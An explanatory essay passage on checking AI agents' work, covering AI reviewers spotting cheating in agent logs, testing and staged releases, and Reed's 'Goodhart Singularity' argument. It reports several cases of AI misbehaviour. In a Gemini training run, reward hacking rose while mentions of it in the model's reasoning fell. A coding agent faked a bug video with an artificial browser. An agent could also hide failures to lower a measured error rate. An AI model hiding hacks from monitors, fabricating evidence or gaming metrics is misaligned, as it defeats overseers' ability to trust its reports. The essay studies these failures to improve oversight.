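AI reviewers are less reliable at finding cheating in long logs. Li and colleagues gave eight models 169 logs in which a research agent had cheated and asked them to identify the commands responsible. The median log had 264 commands, and typically only one was part of a cheat. The best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 64.9 out of 100. The researchers had planted the cheating in 128 of the logs, partly because agents rarely cheated when their instructions forbade it. Every log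 contained cheating, so the test doesn't measure how often a reviewer would flag cheating in a log that had none.

Luu relies more on testing than on reading code. He used to work at the chip maker Centaur, where engineers did not review one another's code by default. About 1,000 machines generated and ran tests around the clock, and by his account the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. This approach is attractive for agents because they can produce more code than anyone can read. But Luu acknowledges that a solution can pass a strict correctness test and still be worse than another in ways the test doesn't cover. Langfuse, for example, could not have learned from heavy testing whether users wanted to approve a plan before the agent changed their code.

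In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small share of users first and extends it to others if nothing goes wrong. Luu recommends staged releases, logs and support tickets as sources of outside feedback. At his company, agents turn support tickets into proposed fixes, which people review. The agents also try to add tests that would catch the same fault again.

Few users complain, so the company can't rely on complaints to find faults. When Luu compared major incidents with support tickets, he typically found about 200 affected users for each ticket. At that rate, a release to 10,000 users that fails for 1% of them would produce half a ticket on average. For subtle faults, he guesses the ratio could exceed 10,000 to one. The company therefore has to compare measurements from the two versions. It would need about 86,000 requests for each version to reliably detect a rise in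 the error rate from 0.50% to 0.60% (with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level). Staged release also misses harm that appears only after the trial ends, and ChatGPT's sycophantic update had done well in a trial of this kind.

### When a check becomes a target

A check can lose its value once a system learns to satisfy it. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it to find out whether a model is taking shortcuts, because models often mention them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, on a model Google did not release, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning too.

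According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought it was becoming more honest, but signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks it failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. If the total number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

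In a similar run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the change, though the evidence comes from a single small model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the case to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

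Human reviewers can be fooled too. Luu once asked a coding agent to find the change that had introduced a bug, and then for a video as proof. The video showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. When Luu tried both versions himself, he found the agent had built an artificial browser environment to fake the bug. A reviewer who approves work based on the agent's own evidence gives the agent a reason to make that evidence convincing, whether or not the work is sound.

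A guardrail can fail in the same way. If a website's error rate must stay below a limit, an agent can make failed searches return an empty page instead of an error message, which lowers the measured rate without helping customers. As with a held-out test, a team can protect some checks by keeping their results out of the optimisation loop and using them only to decide what to investigate.

### The "Goodhart Singularity"

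Some people expect that once AI systems can do AI research by themselves, they will quickly become superhuman in every field without leaving the data centre. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that a shortage of real-world feedback will prevent this. His argument has three premises:

1. Skill in a field takes practice in that field. AI models are very good at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others, and Reed thinks this depends mostly on what they have practised. Companies build many of the practice environments one at a time, and an engineer may spend a week on a single weakness.
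2. AI companies lack the data for most kinds of practice. For most jobs, the text that models learn from describes the work but does not record anyone doing it, much as chess commentary differs from chess games. Learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no examples. Reed makes an exception for coding, where the text is the work.
3. Companies cannot simulate the missing data. Without real results, an AI system can't tell whether its successor is better at a job or only at the benchmark for that job. Some information, such as what customers will choose to buy, does not exist until they choose.

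Reed concludes that an isolated AI system improving itself against benchmarks would only seem to approach superintelligence. Real progress in most fields would require companies to deploy their models in practical work and learn from the results. To support the third premise, he cites a finding that the maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept.

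The third premise doesn't hold where a program can check results exactly. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Unless the checker has a bug, any proof it accepts is valid, however many attempts the optimisation loop makes. Checking a proof also requires no customers or field trials. People have already used AI to solve open problems in mathematics.

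Even then, the statement being proved may not match what people meant. Suppose a programmer asks for a proof that a sorting routine always returns a list in order. A routine that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because the programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. But a person can usually check a short statement more easily than a long program. Exact checking narrows Reed's conclusion but doesn't refute it, because his main examples are curing Alzheimer's disease, designing drones and managing large companies.

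Keep-if-better loops have also produced real gains outside mathematics, such as Shopify's faster build and the program that identifies Quran verses. The Quran program's recordings came from people using the app, which fits Reed's view of where useful feedback comes from.

Reed's first premise is uncertain because nobody knows how far skills learned in one field will carry over to others. He concedes that he may be underestimating this. He also doesn't show how much real-world feedback a system needs. Bertran and colleagues' agents did equally well without seeing full scores, so a little information from a good test can help a lot. The delay may depend more on how long each test takes. A loop can try dozens of programs on recorded data overnight, but a clinical trial of one Alzheimer's drug can take years.
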